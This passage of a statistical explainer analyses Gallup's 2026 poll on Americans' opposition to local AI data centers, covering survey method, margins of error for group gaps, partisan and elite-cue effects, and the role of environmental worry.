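# Partisan, environmental and demographic divides in Gallup's 2026 poll on AI data centers

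## What did Gallup ask, and how exact are its figures?

An AI data center is a building full of computers that train or run artificial intelligence (AI) models, with the power supply and cooling they need. Large centers use a lot of electricity. When Caltech researchers described a very large center to people in their own survey, they compared its monthly use to that of 100,000 homes. The centers also take up a lot of land, and many need large amounts of water for cooling.

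By early 2026 these demands had set off disputes in many American towns. In Saline, Michigan, many residents of a rural community opposed a $16 billion center that the developer Related Digital was building for Oracle and OpenAI. They worried about losing farmland, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Not in my backyard*. Tom's Hardware described public hearings as battlegrounds and reported that some local officials who backed a project later resigned or lost their seats. *Americans do not want AI data centers in their backyards* (Bonifield, 2026) reported that Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed an 18-month moratorium on new data centers, citing jobs.

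Gallup, the American polling company, first asked the public about building AI data centers in March 2026. Of 1,000 adults, 71% said they would oppose one in their area and 27% said they would favor one. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), published in May, reports these results and draws on two surveys. Every difference between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans or women and men, comes from Gallup's telephone poll of March 2-18 (the March survey). The reasons people gave come from a web survey that Gallup ran in April (the April survey).

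### The March survey

Gallup asked respondents about "the construction of a data center in your area" and gave its purpose as "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology in the U.S." They could "strongly favor, somewhat favor, somewhat oppose, or strongly oppose" it. Of the respondents, 7% strongly favored construction, 20% somewhat favored it, 23% somewhat opposed it, 48% strongly opposed it and 3% had no opinion. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) Total opposition, the share who somewhat or strongly oppose a center, is therefore 71%.

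Gallup did not tell respondents how near "your area" was, how big the data center would be, or what jobs or tax revenue it might bring. Its interviewers also did not offer a neutral answer. The 3% are people who said they did not know or declined to reply. In Caltech's survey, which offered "not sure" as an option, more than a quarter of respondents chose it.

Gallup asked the question in its yearly poll on the environment. According to the questionnaire released with the results (Gallup, 2026), the interviewer first announced "a list of environmental problems" in question 14 and asked how much the respondent personally worried about each. Entry 14K was "the environmental impact of artificial intelligence, or AI, data centers". The interviewer asked about building one later, in question 51. Hearing AI data centers classed as an environmental problem first may have raised opposition somewhat.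 But Democrats and Republicans, or men and women, heard these questions in the same order, so the order can distort a gap between two groups only if one reacts to it more strongly. Gallup also rotated question 51 with question 50, about a nuclear plant in the respondent's area, so some people answered the nuclear question first.

Gallup dialed random landline and cell phone numbers across all 50 states and the District of Columbia. It required at least 80% of the interviews to be on cell phones. On landlines, interviewers asked for the household member with the next birthday so that the sample wouldn't over-represent people who usually answer the phone. Interviewers spoke Spanish with people who mainly speak Spanish.

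No telephone sample matches the population exactly, so Gallup weighted the answers, counting people from underrepresented groups as more than one respondent and people from overrepresented groups as less than one. The weights bring the sample into line with targets for sex, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education, region, population density, type of phone service and party identification. For age or education, Gallup could use national figures from the Census Bureau's Current Population Survey, but no census records party identification, so Gallup used the average of its own three most recent polls. Weighting by party keeps the national figure from shifting when one party's supporters happen to answer the phone more often that month. It doesn't correct errors within a party, so if the Republicans who agreed to an interview were unusually hostile to data centers, the figure for Republicans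 would still be wrong.

### The April survey

Gallup conducted the April survey online with members of the Gallup Panel, a standing pool of people who take its surveys. Bonifield gives the number of respondents as 2,054. Gallup asked them to explain in their own words why they favored or opposed construction in their area, then sorted the answers into categories. Someone who would have ticked "higher electricity bills" on a checklist may not think to write it down, so a low percentage for a reason shows that few people raised it, but not how many would agree with it.

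One answer could also fall into several categories. The Washington Times (2026) lists the main categories among opponents at 50%, 22%, 20%, 16%, 14% and 14%, which add up to 136%.

The full April sample had 2,054 respondents. If it was weighted about as heavily as the March sample, its margin of sampling error would be about ±2.8 points. The percentages for reasons are based on fewer people. If the panel divided as the March respondents did, it included roughly 1,460 opponents, with a margin of about ±3.3 points, and 550 supporters, with a margin of about ±5.4. A difference of two or three points between two reasons is too small to rank them.

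Gallup surveyed different people in March and April, so individual respondents' answers cannot be matched across the two surveys. Jones reports the April reasons for opponents and supporters as whole groups. Readers therefore cannot use the April percentages to attribute the larger share of Democrats who strongly opposed data centers in March to any particular reason, such as water use.

### How large a gap has to be

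Gallup puts the margin of sampling error for the whole March sample at ±4 points. In 95 of 100 such samples, the true share would fall within 4 points of the poll figure. Total opposition, at 71%, is clearly a majority even allowing for this error, while strong opposition, at 48%, could be slightly under or over half of all adults.

The ±4 does not apply to the groups, which are smaller, and still less to the gap between two groups, where both figures are uncertain. To work out a margin for gaps it is necessary to know how much precision Gallup lost through weighting. In a simple random sample, where every respondent counts equally, the margin is

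margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the share of people who give a certain answer, n is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the multiplier that corresponds to 95 samples in 100. The margin is widest when p is one half, where it is 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 respondents.

Gallup's published margin of 4 points is wider than the 3.1 points for a simple random sample of the same size because it includes the effect of weighting. Weighting makes some people count for more than others, so the result depends more heavily on whom the interviewers happened to reach. The design effect, D, is the factor by which weighting raises the variance of an estimate. Variance is proportional to the square of the margin, so D = (4 / 3.1)², or about 1.7. Gallup's 1,000 interviews are therefore about as informative as 590 from a simple random sample.

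The estimate is a little rough, because Gallup rounds its margins. A true margin anywhere from 3.5 to 4.5 points would appear as ±4, and D could then lie between 1.3 and 2.1. Gallup also gives a margin of ±6 for questions that it put to only half of the sample, 500 people. If weighting cost about as much precision there, D has to be at least 1.6. Comparable polls point to the lower part of the remaining range:

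- Cluverius and Castro Cornejo (2026), in *UMass Lowell / YouGov National Survey of American Adults*, also had 1,000 respondents in March 2026. Their margin of ±4.05, which includes design effects, implies a D of 1.7.
- The AP-NORC Center (2026) reported ±3.8 for 1,117 adults in May, which again implies 1.7.
- The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) published its design effect outright, 1.67 for 1,320 adults. Multiplying the variance by that figure reproduces the center's stated margin of ±3.48 to within about a hundredth of a point.

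If Gallup's true design effect were 2.1 instead, all the thresholds below would rise by about a tenth.

For a gap between two groups, the variances of the two figures add up:

margin of a gap = 1.96 × √( D × [ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ] )

If about half the people in each of two groups of 300 give a particular answer, each group's figure has a margin of error of ±7.4 points, and the gap between the groups has a margin of ±10.4. When the shares are nearer 70%, the gap's margin is ±9.6. Two groups of this size therefore need to differ by roughly 10 points before sampling error becomes an unlikely explanation. A reader who applied the headline margin of ±4 would treat a 6-point gap as real, though it could easily have arisen by chance.

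Gallup's crosstabs, the tables that split the answers by group, give percentages but not the number of respondents in each group, so the formula's n₁ and n₂ are missing. Some pollsters publish these numbers. Ipsos (2026) listed 383 Republicans, 358 Democrats and 505 independents in a March poll of 1,272 adults, with a margin of error for each group. The AP-NORC Center did the same in May, with 412 Republicans and 486 Democrats, counting independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

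The sizes of Gallup's groups have to be assumed. For the parties, they can reasonably be based on the Ipsos poll from the same month, in which about 40% of respondents were independents, 30% Republicans and 28% Democrats. In a sample of 1,000, that makes about 400, 300 and 280 people. Men and women would number about 500 each. Gallup's actual group sizes may have been higher or lower.

| Assumed size of the two groups | Gap needed when shares are near 50% | Gap needed when shares are near 70% |
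|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 8.1 points | 7.4 points |
| 300 and 300 | 10.4 points | 9.6 points |
| 280 and 300 | 10.6 points | 9.7 points |
| 200 and 300 | 11.7 points | 10.7 points |
| 200 and 200 | 12.8 points | 11.7 points |

The middle column suits comparisons of strong opposition, which is close to half in most groups, and the right-hand column suits total opposition.

These thresholds are also approximate because the design effect may differ between groups. In the AP-NORC Center's poll, the published margins imply a design effect of about 1.5 for Republicans and 1.7 for Democrats. Gallup reports whole percentages, so a reader who adds "somewhat oppose" to "strongly oppose" in two groups and then subtracts one total from the other can be off by up to 2 points from rounding alone. A gap within one point of its threshold is best treated as inconclusive.

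Two groups may differ even when the gap between them falls short of the threshold. With 300 people in each group, a real difference of 6 points would usually go undetected. A gap can also pass the threshold by chance, and this becomes more likely with more comparisons. Gallup's table for the data center question splits the sample by sex, race, age, education, party and income, which allows 14 comparisons between pairs of groups for any one answer. With a false alarm rate of one in 20, it would not be surprising if one of the 14 passed its threshold by chance. A gap is more likely to be real if it is far above the threshold or appears again in another poll.

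None of this accounts for errors from sources other than chance. Gallup warns that question wording and the practical difficulties of polling can also bias results, and there is no formula for calculating the size of that bias.

### Two misreadings in press coverage

The figure of 56% for Democrats is the share who strongly oppose a data center in their area. The Washington Times reported it as the share with a "not in my backyard" attitude, alongside 48% of independents and 39% of Republicans, which wrongly implies that most Republicans would not object to a data center nearby. These figures cannot be total opposition, because the national total is 71%, higher than all three. With people who are somewhat opposed included, the figures are 75% of Democrats, 74% of independents and 63% of Republicans, the numbers that Bonifield gave.

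The percentages for reasons can also be misread, because they are shares of opponents or supporters, not of all adults. When Jones writes that half mention the use of resources, he means half of opponents, and the 55% who mention jobs are 55% of supporters. Semafor correctly reported that 56% of Democrats are strongly opposed, but its next sentence attributed the concern about resources to half of "those opponents", which a reader could easily take to mean half of those Democrats. If opinion in April was split as it was in March, about 36% of all adults mentioned resources as a reason for opposition, and about 15% mentioned jobs as a reason for support. The share for jobs is smaller, despite the higher percentage among supporters, because there were far fewer supporters than opponents.

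## How far apart are Democrats, independents and Republicans?

In the March survey, majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans opposed an AI data center in their area. Republicans were less likely than the other two groups to oppose one, and fewer of them felt strongly about it.

| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly favor | 4% | 7% | 9% |
| Somewhat favor | 19% | 17% | 25% |
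| Somewhat oppose | 19% | 26% | 24% |
| Strongly oppose | 56% | 48% | 39% |
| No opinion | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| **Total in favor** | 23% | 24% | 34% |
| **Total opposition** | 75% | 74% | 63% |

Democrats and Republicans are 12 points apart in total opposition to a local data center and 17 points apart in strong opposition. Few people in any party strongly favor one. Strong opponents outnumber strong supporters by more than four to one among Republicans and by 14 to one among Democrats.

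### Are the gaps larger than sampling error?

With about 300 people in each party, the margin formula gives:

strong opposition: 56 − 39 = 17 ± 10.3 points

total opposition: 75 − 63 = 12 ± 9.6 points

Both gaps exceed their margins of error. The true gap in strong opposition is probably between 7 and 27 points. The evidence for a gap in total opposition is weaker, with a range of about 2 to 22 points. Rounding could also have inflated that gap by up to 2 points, which would leave it barely above the margin.

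Neither result depends much on the assumed group sizes. The 17-point gap would exceed its margin of error if each party had at least about 110 respondents, and the 12-point gap would if each had at least about 190. In a January survey, Pew Research Center (2026) counted 28% of adults as Republicans and 26% as Democrats. Those shares would mean 280 Republicans and 260 Democrats in Gallup's sample, with margins of 10.8 points for the 17-point gap and 10.1 points for the 12-point gap. Unequal design effects for the two parties, such as those implied by a January poll from the AP-NORC Center (2026), would barely change the margins.

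The parties appear to differ more in how strongly people feel than in whether they are for or against, but this is harder to establish. The gap between Democrats and Republicans is 17 points for strong opposition but 12 points for all opposition, because more Republicans than Democrats are somewhat opposed (24% against 19%). That 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 8.6 points, so chance could have produced it. Among opponents, about 75% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans are strongly opposed. This 13-point gap is too close to its margin of error, about 12 points, to settle the matter.

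Total opposition among independents is within a point of the Democrats' and 11 points above the Republicans', which is more than the margin of error of about 9 points for that gap. Their strong opposition is 8 points below the Democrats' and 9 points above the Republicans', but with roughly 400 independents in the sample, either gap would need to be nearly 10 points to exceed the margin of error. The survey is therefore good evidence that independents are more likely than Republicans to oppose data centers, but it does not show that they feel less strongly than Democrats.

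Many independents lean toward a party. In Pew Research Center's survey, 18% of all adults leaned Republican and 21% leaned Democratic without identifying with either party. Gallup's table does not separate these leaners, so there could be a sizable difference between Republican and Democratic leaners within the 74% figure for independents.

### Party gaps on other questions in the same survey

A gap of 12 or 17 points is small for an American poll on the environment. In the same March interviews, 91% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans said the government was doing too little to protect the environment, according to Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Environment Hits New Low*. Republicans were about four times as likely as Democrats to rate environmental quality as excellent or good.

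| Question in the March survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government is doing too little for the environment | 91% | 23% | 68 points |
| Quality of the environment is getting better | 6% | 60% | 54 points |
| Quality of the environment is excellent or good | 16% | 63% | 47 points |
| Worry a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centers | 56% | 27% | 29 points |
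| Strongly oppose a data center in their area | 56% | 39% | 17 points |
| Strongly oppose a nuclear plant in their area | 42% | 26% | 16 points |
| Oppose a nuclear plant in their area, total | 57% | 43% | 14 points |
| Oppose a data center in their area, total | 75% | 63% | 12 points |

The three largest gaps are a high standard for comparison, because people answering those questions are partly judging how the country is doing under its president. Gallup has found that Democrats' and Republicans' views on whether the environment is improving change sharply when the presidency changes hands. People have less reason to judge the government when they are asked about a data center nearby.

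The nuclear plant is a closer match. Gallup asked about it in nearly the same words, with the same four answers, and found party gaps of almost the same size. Independents were again close to Democrats, with 54% opposed to a nuclear plant compared with 57% of Democrats. But all three groups were more opposed to a data center, and by similar amounts, with opposition 20 points higher among Republicans, 20 among independents and 18 among Democrats. Most Republicans (56%) favored a nuclear plant in their area, while only 34% favored a data center.

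More Republicans strongly opposed having an AI data center nearby (39%) than worried a great deal about the centers' environmental impact (27%). So at least 12% of Republicans were strongly opposed without worrying a great deal about that impact. Among Democrats, both shares were 56%.

### What party leaders said, and when

People often take their view of a policy from politicians they trust, or reject a policy because politicians they dislike support it. Political scientists call these politicians' public positions "party cues." Cues could have influenced answers to the March survey only if politicians had given them by March 18, when Gallup finished interviewing.

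The Trump administration had been promoting data centers for months by then. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it promised to speed up permits for energy infrastructure and expand the electric grid, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). In January 2026 Trump wrote on social media that "Data Centers are key" to American dominance in AI, according to Viral Trends Report's *Data centers are a growing political issue* (2026), a repost of a POLITICO article.

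The administration's most prominent event on data centers took place on March 4, the third day of interviewing, when Trump hosted seven technology companies at the White House to sign the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Newsday (2026) reported that the companies agreed to build or buy the power their data centers need and to pay for upgrades to the grid. Trump said that data centers "need some PR help" because people expected them to raise electricity prices. His adviser David Sacks contrasted the pledge with "Bernie Sanders' total ban on new data centers", in remarks collected in the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). People interviewed after that day could have heard the issue described as a contest between Trump and a leading figure of the left. Gallup's tables don't separate early interviews from late ones, so they can't show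 whether the event changed anyone's answer.

Sanders, a senator from Vermont who caucuses with the Democrats, called for a national moratorium on December 16, 2025, eleven weeks before the first interviews. He was probably the first member of Congress to do so, according to *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025). He and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, a week after interviewing for the March survey ended. The bill would stop construction until Congress had adopted safeguards for AI safety, workers, utility prices and the environment (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The announcement cannot have affected the March survey, but it could have affected the April one.

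Other Democrats had taken milder positions. Mikie Sherrill in New Jersey and Abigail Spanberger in Virginia won governorships in 2025 after promising to regulate data centers and their energy use more closely. Gov. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania proposed safeguards for electricity customers in February 2026. E&E News' *Pallone plots data center crackdown* reported that, as late as July, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told union leaders that his caucus had "not said, 'Don't build data centers.'"

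Republicans also heard differing messages about data centers from their party's politicians. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a representative from Georgia, attacked Trump's executive order on data center permits on July 24, 2025, more than seven months before the poll. She warned that the order ignored the centers' heavy water use (Willson, 2025, *Marjorie Taylor Greene blasts Trump over AI environmental impacts*). Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, also proposed protections for residents in 2025.

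Thomas Massie of Kentucky spoke up too late to influence the March survey. He objected to a bill that would have limited lawsuits over data centers' environmental reviews. A House committee was due to consider the bill on March 26, eight days after interviewing ended. Massie argued that no industry deserves special treatment (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026, *Republicans split on how to legislate on data centers*), but he did not call for a halt to construction. Rep. Nancy Mace of South Carolina called for a one-year halt in her state, but not until May 18 (Office of Rep. Nancy Mace, 2026, *Rep. Nancy Mace Calls For One-Year Moratorium On New Data Centers*).

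By the time Gallup conducted its interviews, Republicans had heard clear support for construction from their president and scattered objections from others in the party. Democrats had heard one prominent call for a halt, along with calls for regulation.

### Could leaders' cues have produced the gap?

The gap runs in the direction that cues from Trump would produce, and a POLITICO poll from January 2026 offers some more specific support for that explanation. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024 and called themselves MAGA Republicans, 55% supported a new data center in their local area, compared with 38% of Trump's other voters and 36% of people who voted for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate. One would expect this pattern if loyalty to Trump were raising support. But MAGA Republicans may differ from other Trump voters in many ways, including how much they care about the environment,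 and the poll does not show how much of the difference in support is due to Trump's statements.

The same poll also tested a version of the question that named Trump. Plautz and Marshall (2026), in *What do people know about data centers?*, report that 49% of Harris voters supported a plan to build more data centers across the country. When the pollster described the plan as a push by Trump to develop AI models, their support fell to 28%. Support among voters undecided about the midterm elections fell from 36% to 15%. Because the second version added both Trump and AI, either could have caused the drop. Plautz and Marshall report Trump voters' support only for the first version, at 61%, so it is unclear whether his name raised their support. Gallup's question mentioned AI but not Trump, so he could have influenced its respondents' answers only if they already connected him with data centers.

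Opinion on a new issue can divide by party within months, as it did on the Green New Deal, a plan by congressional Democrats for public investment to fight climate change. Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in Awareness of and Support for the Green New Deal*, compared surveys from December 2018 and April 2019. Republicans became much more familiar with the plan and much more opposed to it, and opposition was especially strong among those who had heard "a lot" about it. Support among Democrats stayed high. *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal* (2019) linked the drop in Republican support to both growing familiarity and conservative media. These links may not be causal, because the research did not randomly assign people to watch conservative news.

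Data centers could follow the same path, but the March survey cannot show whether they had begun to, because there is no earlier Gallup figure to compare it with. The cases also differ in that the Green New Deal was a Democratic proposal from the start, while companies propose data centers and local officials of both parties approve them.

Experiments allow firmer conclusions about cause because researchers can randomly assign who sees a cue from party leaders. In *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, Tappin (2023) reanalyzed earlier data and ran a new experiment on 34 American policy issues. The effect of leaders' cues varied widely from issue to issue, and this variation alone could amount to a third to two-thirds of the variation between earlier studies' findings. An average effect from other issues is therefore a poor guide to data centers.

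Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence*, reported two large experiments in which people relied less on party cues when they had information about the policy. Getting people to think harder did not have this effect. Many Americans had little information about data centers in early 2026. About a quarter of the people in the POLITICO poll did not know what a data center was or misidentified its main function. Party cues could have influenced these people more, provided they had heard them. But respondents also ranked data center construction last among the country's top issues, so many may have missed what politicians were saying about it.

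Party cues can also have little effect on views of an unfamiliar technology. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* describes an experiment on proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The share of Democrats who wanted both this technology and emissions cuts rose from 62% to 65% when a message came from a source in their own party. Republicans' policy preferences barely changed. A single message is much weaker than months of news coverage, so party cues could still have a larger effect on views of data centers.

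The nuclear plant question is a better reason for caution, because the same people answered it in the same interviews. Republicans were more willing than Democrats to accept a nuclear plant in their area, by about the same margin as for a data center. A general difference in how the parties view large industrial facilities could therefore explain the data center gap, even if Trump's and Sanders's statements about data centers had no effect. But party leaders may also have influenced opinion on nuclear power, and each gap is uncertain by about 10 points, so the comparison could miss an effect of several points from leaders' statements.

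Cues are also a poor explanation for how widespread the opposition is. Among Republicans, 63% opposed construction, whereas most would have favored it if they had simply adopted the president's position. Democrats had no agreed party position against construction to adopt. Independents, who have no party leader to follow, opposed data centers as often as Democrats did. At most, cues could plausibly explain why Republicans were somewhat less opposed than everyone else, and perhaps why more Democrats were strongly opposed.

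Politicians may also have been following voters. Representative Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, said he decided to call for a national moratorium because of community opposition in his district, according to E&E News. Plautz (2026), in *The right rises against data centers*, reported in July that grassroots opposition was pushing Republican officials to call for more limits. When leaders follow voters, the two agree even if the leaders persuaded nobody.

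Trump was still arguing for construction after the poll, writing that communities should refuse data centers only if they want to end up "backwards and poor" (quoted in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*, 2026). *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) identifies 42 questions about data centers on local ballots on November 3, and voters took the restrictive side on all of them. Of the 38 jurisdictions that Miklian could match to the 2024 presidential results, 29 had voted Republican. About 80% of voters took the restrictive side in Trenton, Ohio, where Trump had won 77% of the two-party vote, compared with 82% in Granville, Ohio, where Harris had won 65%. These local results don't show how individual Republicans voted, and towns that put a data center question on the ballot are likely to be towns where the issue had already caused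 a dispute. But in a town as Republican as Trenton, a majority that large would be almost impossible without many of Trump's own voters.

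## Does concern about the environment divide people more than party does?

Concern about the environment divides opinion on data centers more than party does. Jones reports that in the March survey, 78% of adults who worry about the quality of the environment opposed a data center in their area, compared with a narrow majority (52%) of those who do not. That 26-point gap is more than twice the 12-point gap in total opposition between Democrats and Republicans.

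This worry is about the environment in general, not data centers in particular. Every March, Gallup reads people a list of national problems, including "the quality of the environment" and "the availability and affordability of energy", and asks whether they personally worry about each one a great deal, a fair amount, only a little or not at all. Opinion on data centers differed much less by worry about energy than by worry about the environment. Among people who worry about energy, 73% were opposed, compared with 65% of those who do not.

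### Who counts as worried?

Jones divides people into worried and not worried without saying which of the four answers count as worried. Readers can work this out from the overall figure of 71%, which must be the average of the two groups' figures, weighted by group size.

The sizes for energy are known. According to Gallup's *U.S. Energy Concerns Not Spiking in War's Early Stages*, 35% of adults worried a great deal in March 2026, 35% a fair amount, 21% only a little and 8% not at all. If "worried" means the top two answers, total opposition should be

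(0.70 × 73 + 0.29 × 65) / 0.99 = 70.7%

which rounds to the published 71%. If only "a great deal" counted as worry, the same sum would give 68%.

For the environment, the calculation can run the other way and find the share of adults who are worried, w:

78w + 52(1 − w) = 71, so w = 19 / 26, or about 73%

Because the three published percentages are rounded, the share could be anywhere from 69% to 77%. That range fits the people who worry about the environment either a great deal or a fair amount. Gallup found that 43% gave the first answer and 29% the second in March 2025, a total of 72%, and worry about the environment was generally unchanged a year later. The share cannot be those who worry a great deal alone, because *Healthcare Reclaims Top Spot Among U.S. Domestic Worries* (Gallup, 2026) shows that even healthcare, the top concern, reached only 61% on that answer.

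The "worried" therefore make up close to three-quarters of the country, including many who worry only a fair amount, and the unworried are the remaining quarter.

### Testing the two gaps

These shares imply about 730 worried and 270 unworried respondents for the environment, and about 700 and 290 for energy. With the same design effect as before, the gaps and their margins are:

environment: 78 − 52 = 26 ± 8.7 points

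energy: 73 − 65 = 8 ± 8.3 points

The environment gap is about three times its margin of error and would hold under any reasonable assumptions. The true figure is probably between 17 and 35 points. The energy gap is slightly smaller than its margin of error, so there may be no real difference between people who worry about energy and people who don't.

Electricity bills may still matter to opponents of data centers, because people who told Gallup they worried about the affordability of energy could have been thinking of gasoline. Interviewing began two days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, as gas prices were starting to rise.

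The environment gap in total opposition is 26 points and the party gap is 12. The 14-point difference between them would have a margin of error of about 13 points if the two gaps came from separate samples. The true margin is somewhat smaller because both gaps come from the same people, and since Democrats worry more about the environment than Republicans do, chance would tend to push both gaps in the same direction. The evidence that environmental worry divides people more than party does is therefore fairly good, though not overwhelming. It applies only to total opposition, because Jones does not give strong opposition by environmental worry.

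The comparison also slightly overstates the party gap relative to the gap by worry. The party gap compares Democrats with Republicans and leaves out the independents in between, while the split by worry covers everyone. If Republicans are compared with all other adults, the party gap is about 11 points.

Neither environmental worry nor party predicts an individual's view well. Guessing "opposed" for every respondent would be right 71% of the time, and knowing whether each respondent worried about the environment would not improve that score, since "opposed" is the better guess for both groups. About 14% of all adults, or one in five opponents, opposed a data center without worrying much about the environment. If worry caused the whole 26-point gap between the groups, eliminating it would still leave opposition at around 52%.

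The 52% figure also has a margin of error of about 8 points, since it comes from 270 respondents. Opponents could therefore be anywhere from a 44% minority to a 60% majority of all unworried Americans.

### Could this worry account for the party gap?

In March 2026, 67% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans worried a great deal about the environment. Of the 16 issues on the list, only the distribution of income and wealth divided the parties more. Republicans may be less opposed to data centers simply because fewer of them worry about the environment.

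A worked example can test whether this is consistent with the numbers. It requires the share of each party that worries at least a fair amount, which Gallup published in full for March 2025. At that time, 72% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans worried a great deal. Both shares were a few points higher than in 2026, so the gap between the parties hardly changed.

Suppose that, regardless of party, 78% of worried people and 52% of everyone else oppose data centers. For Democrats, 94% of whom were worried, the predicted opposition is 0.94 × 78 + 0.06 × 52, or about 76%.

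| Party | Worried about the environment (March 2025) | Predicted opposition | Observed opposition (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 94% | 76% | 75% |
| Independents | 73% | 71% | 74% |
| Republicans | 49% | 65% | 63% |

The predicted gap between Democrats and Republicans is 0.45 × 26, or 11.7 points, almost exactly the observed 12. The close match is partly luck, because sampling error in the 26-point figure alone could put the prediction anywhere from 8 to 16 points, and the observed gap is uncertain by nearly 10 points. Using the older data matters much less. If the declines in "a great deal" answers since 2025 had lowered the worried shares to 89% and 45%, the predicted gap would be 11.4 points.

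The same method can test whether party could account for the gap by worry. Suppose everyone opposed data centers at their own party's rate, regardless of worry. The worried would still be slightly more opposed, because more of them are Democrats. With the party sizes assumed earlier, 72% of the worried and 68% of the unworried would be opposed, a gap of 4 points compared with the 26 Gallup found. Party differences could therefore produce only a small part of the gap by worry, whereas differences in worry could produce the whole party gap. Within at least one party, worried and unworried people must disagree about data centers, probably by a lot.

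The example still shows only what is possible. Its main assumption is that worry makes the same difference in every party, and Gallup has not published opposition by party and worry together. Quite different patterns would produce the same published totals. Here is one in which worry matters a great deal among independents and hardly at all among Republicans:

| Share opposed | If worry matters equally in every party | If worry matters little among Republicans |
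|---|---|---|
| Worried Democrats | 78% | 77% |
| Unworried Democrats | 52% | 44% |
| Worried independents | 78% | 85% |
| Unworried independents | 52% | 43% |
| Worried Republicans | 78% | 66% |
| Unworried Republicans | 52% | 60% |

The right-hand column matches all five published figures (75%, 74% and 63% for the parties, and 78% and 52% for the worried and unworried). In that column, worried Republicans are still 11 points less opposed than worried Democrats, so worry would explain very little of the party gap. This pattern is invented and rather odd, and the left-hand column is the simpler guess, but the published percentages cannot rule out the right-hand one.

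Gallup could largely settle the question with interviews it already has, by comparing worried and unworried Republicans. Each group would have about 150 people, enough to detect a gap of 26 points. The same comparison among Democrats would help little, since probably fewer than 20 of those interviewed were unworried.

Even a full table would not show where the worry came from. Gallup has found for years that supporters of the party out of power worry more about national problems. The share of Republicans who worry a great deal, averaged over the issues on Gallup's list, fell from 53% in President Biden's last year to 30% in March 2026, while the Democratic average rose from 37% to 51%. Party loyalty may therefore explain some of the difference in environmental worry. If so, party could affect opinion on data centers through worry, and attributing the gap in opinion to worry instead of party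 would be misleading.

### Worry about the data centers themselves

Gallup asked about eight environmental problems, including the environmental impact of data centers. Of all adults, 46% worried about that impact a great deal and 24% a fair amount. Larger shares, between 50% and 56%, worried a great deal about each of the three water problems on the list.

| Worry about data centers' environmental impact | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
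|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 46% | 56% | 51% | 27% |
| A fair amount | 24% | 24% | 20% | 32% |
| Only a little | 16% | 12% | 17% | 20% |
| Not at all | 13% | 8% | 10% | 20% |

Independents are much closer to Democrats than to Republicans in how much they worry, as they are in opposition to construction. The gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who worry "a great deal" is 29 points, far larger than its margin of error of about 10 points. Including people who worry "a fair amount" narrows the gap to 21 points, because that is the most common answer among Republicans.

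Worry about data centers' effects on the environment is partly separate from general concern for the environment. Only 15% of Republicans worried a great deal about the quality of the environment, but 27% worried a great deal about data centers' effects on it. Among Democrats, the figures were 67% and 56%, so the party gap was a little over half as large on the data center question. The two items were on different lists, one of national problems and one of environmental problems, which may have affected the answers. Still, at least 12% of Republicans worried a great deal about data centers' environmental effects but not about the environment in general.

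Jones notes that levels of worry about data centers largely mirror levels of opposition. While 70% of adults worried at least a fair amount and 71% were opposed, these were not necessarily the same people. Anywhere from 41% to 70% of adults could have been both worried and opposed. Gallup has published no table that breaks down one answer by the other, so the strength of the link is unknown. It is probably strong, since half of the opponents in the April survey mentioned data centers' use of resources without being prompted.

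### Which comes first, the worry or the opposition?

People may oppose a data center because they worry about its environmental impact. Or they may dislike the project for another reason, such as traffic or distrust of AI, and adopt environmental objections afterwards. At a public hearing, objecting to water use is more respectable than objecting to a spoiled view. In either case, the same people would report both worry and opposition.

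The question about worry came first in the interview, so some people who said they worried a great deal may have felt they had to oppose construction to be consistent.

This problem is less likely to affect general worry about the environment. In every reading since 2001, between 62% and 77% of Americans have said they worry about the environment at least a fair amount. Dislike of AI data centers cannot have created a concern that was just as common two decades earlier. The 26-point gap is therefore better evidence that environmental concern contributes to opposition than any link with the data center question could be.

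It is not proof, because something else could cause both. Some people may worry about most things and object to most new projects. But if that were enough to turn people against data centers, those who worry about energy should also differ widely from those who don't, and the gap between them is 8 points, at most slightly more than chance could produce. Distrust of large companies is harder to dismiss. It could make people both more worried about pollution and less willing to have a technology company build nearby, and its effect can't be separated from that of concern for the environment using Gallup's published tables.

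Views of AI's environmental impact have also been less settled than views of the environment in general. In a 2025 poll by the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC) and the AP-NORC Center, 41% of Americans were at least very concerned about that impact. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans by 13 points, the smallest party difference for any industry in the poll, according to EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) reported in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* that the share had risen to 53% a year later, with much of the increase among Democrats. The increase could be a response to news about water and electricity, local fights over construction, or what politicians say about both. To distinguish these explanations, a pollster would have to survey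 the same people before and after a data center was proposed in their area, and see whether the worry or the opposition appeared first.

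## Do sex, age, race, income and region make a difference?

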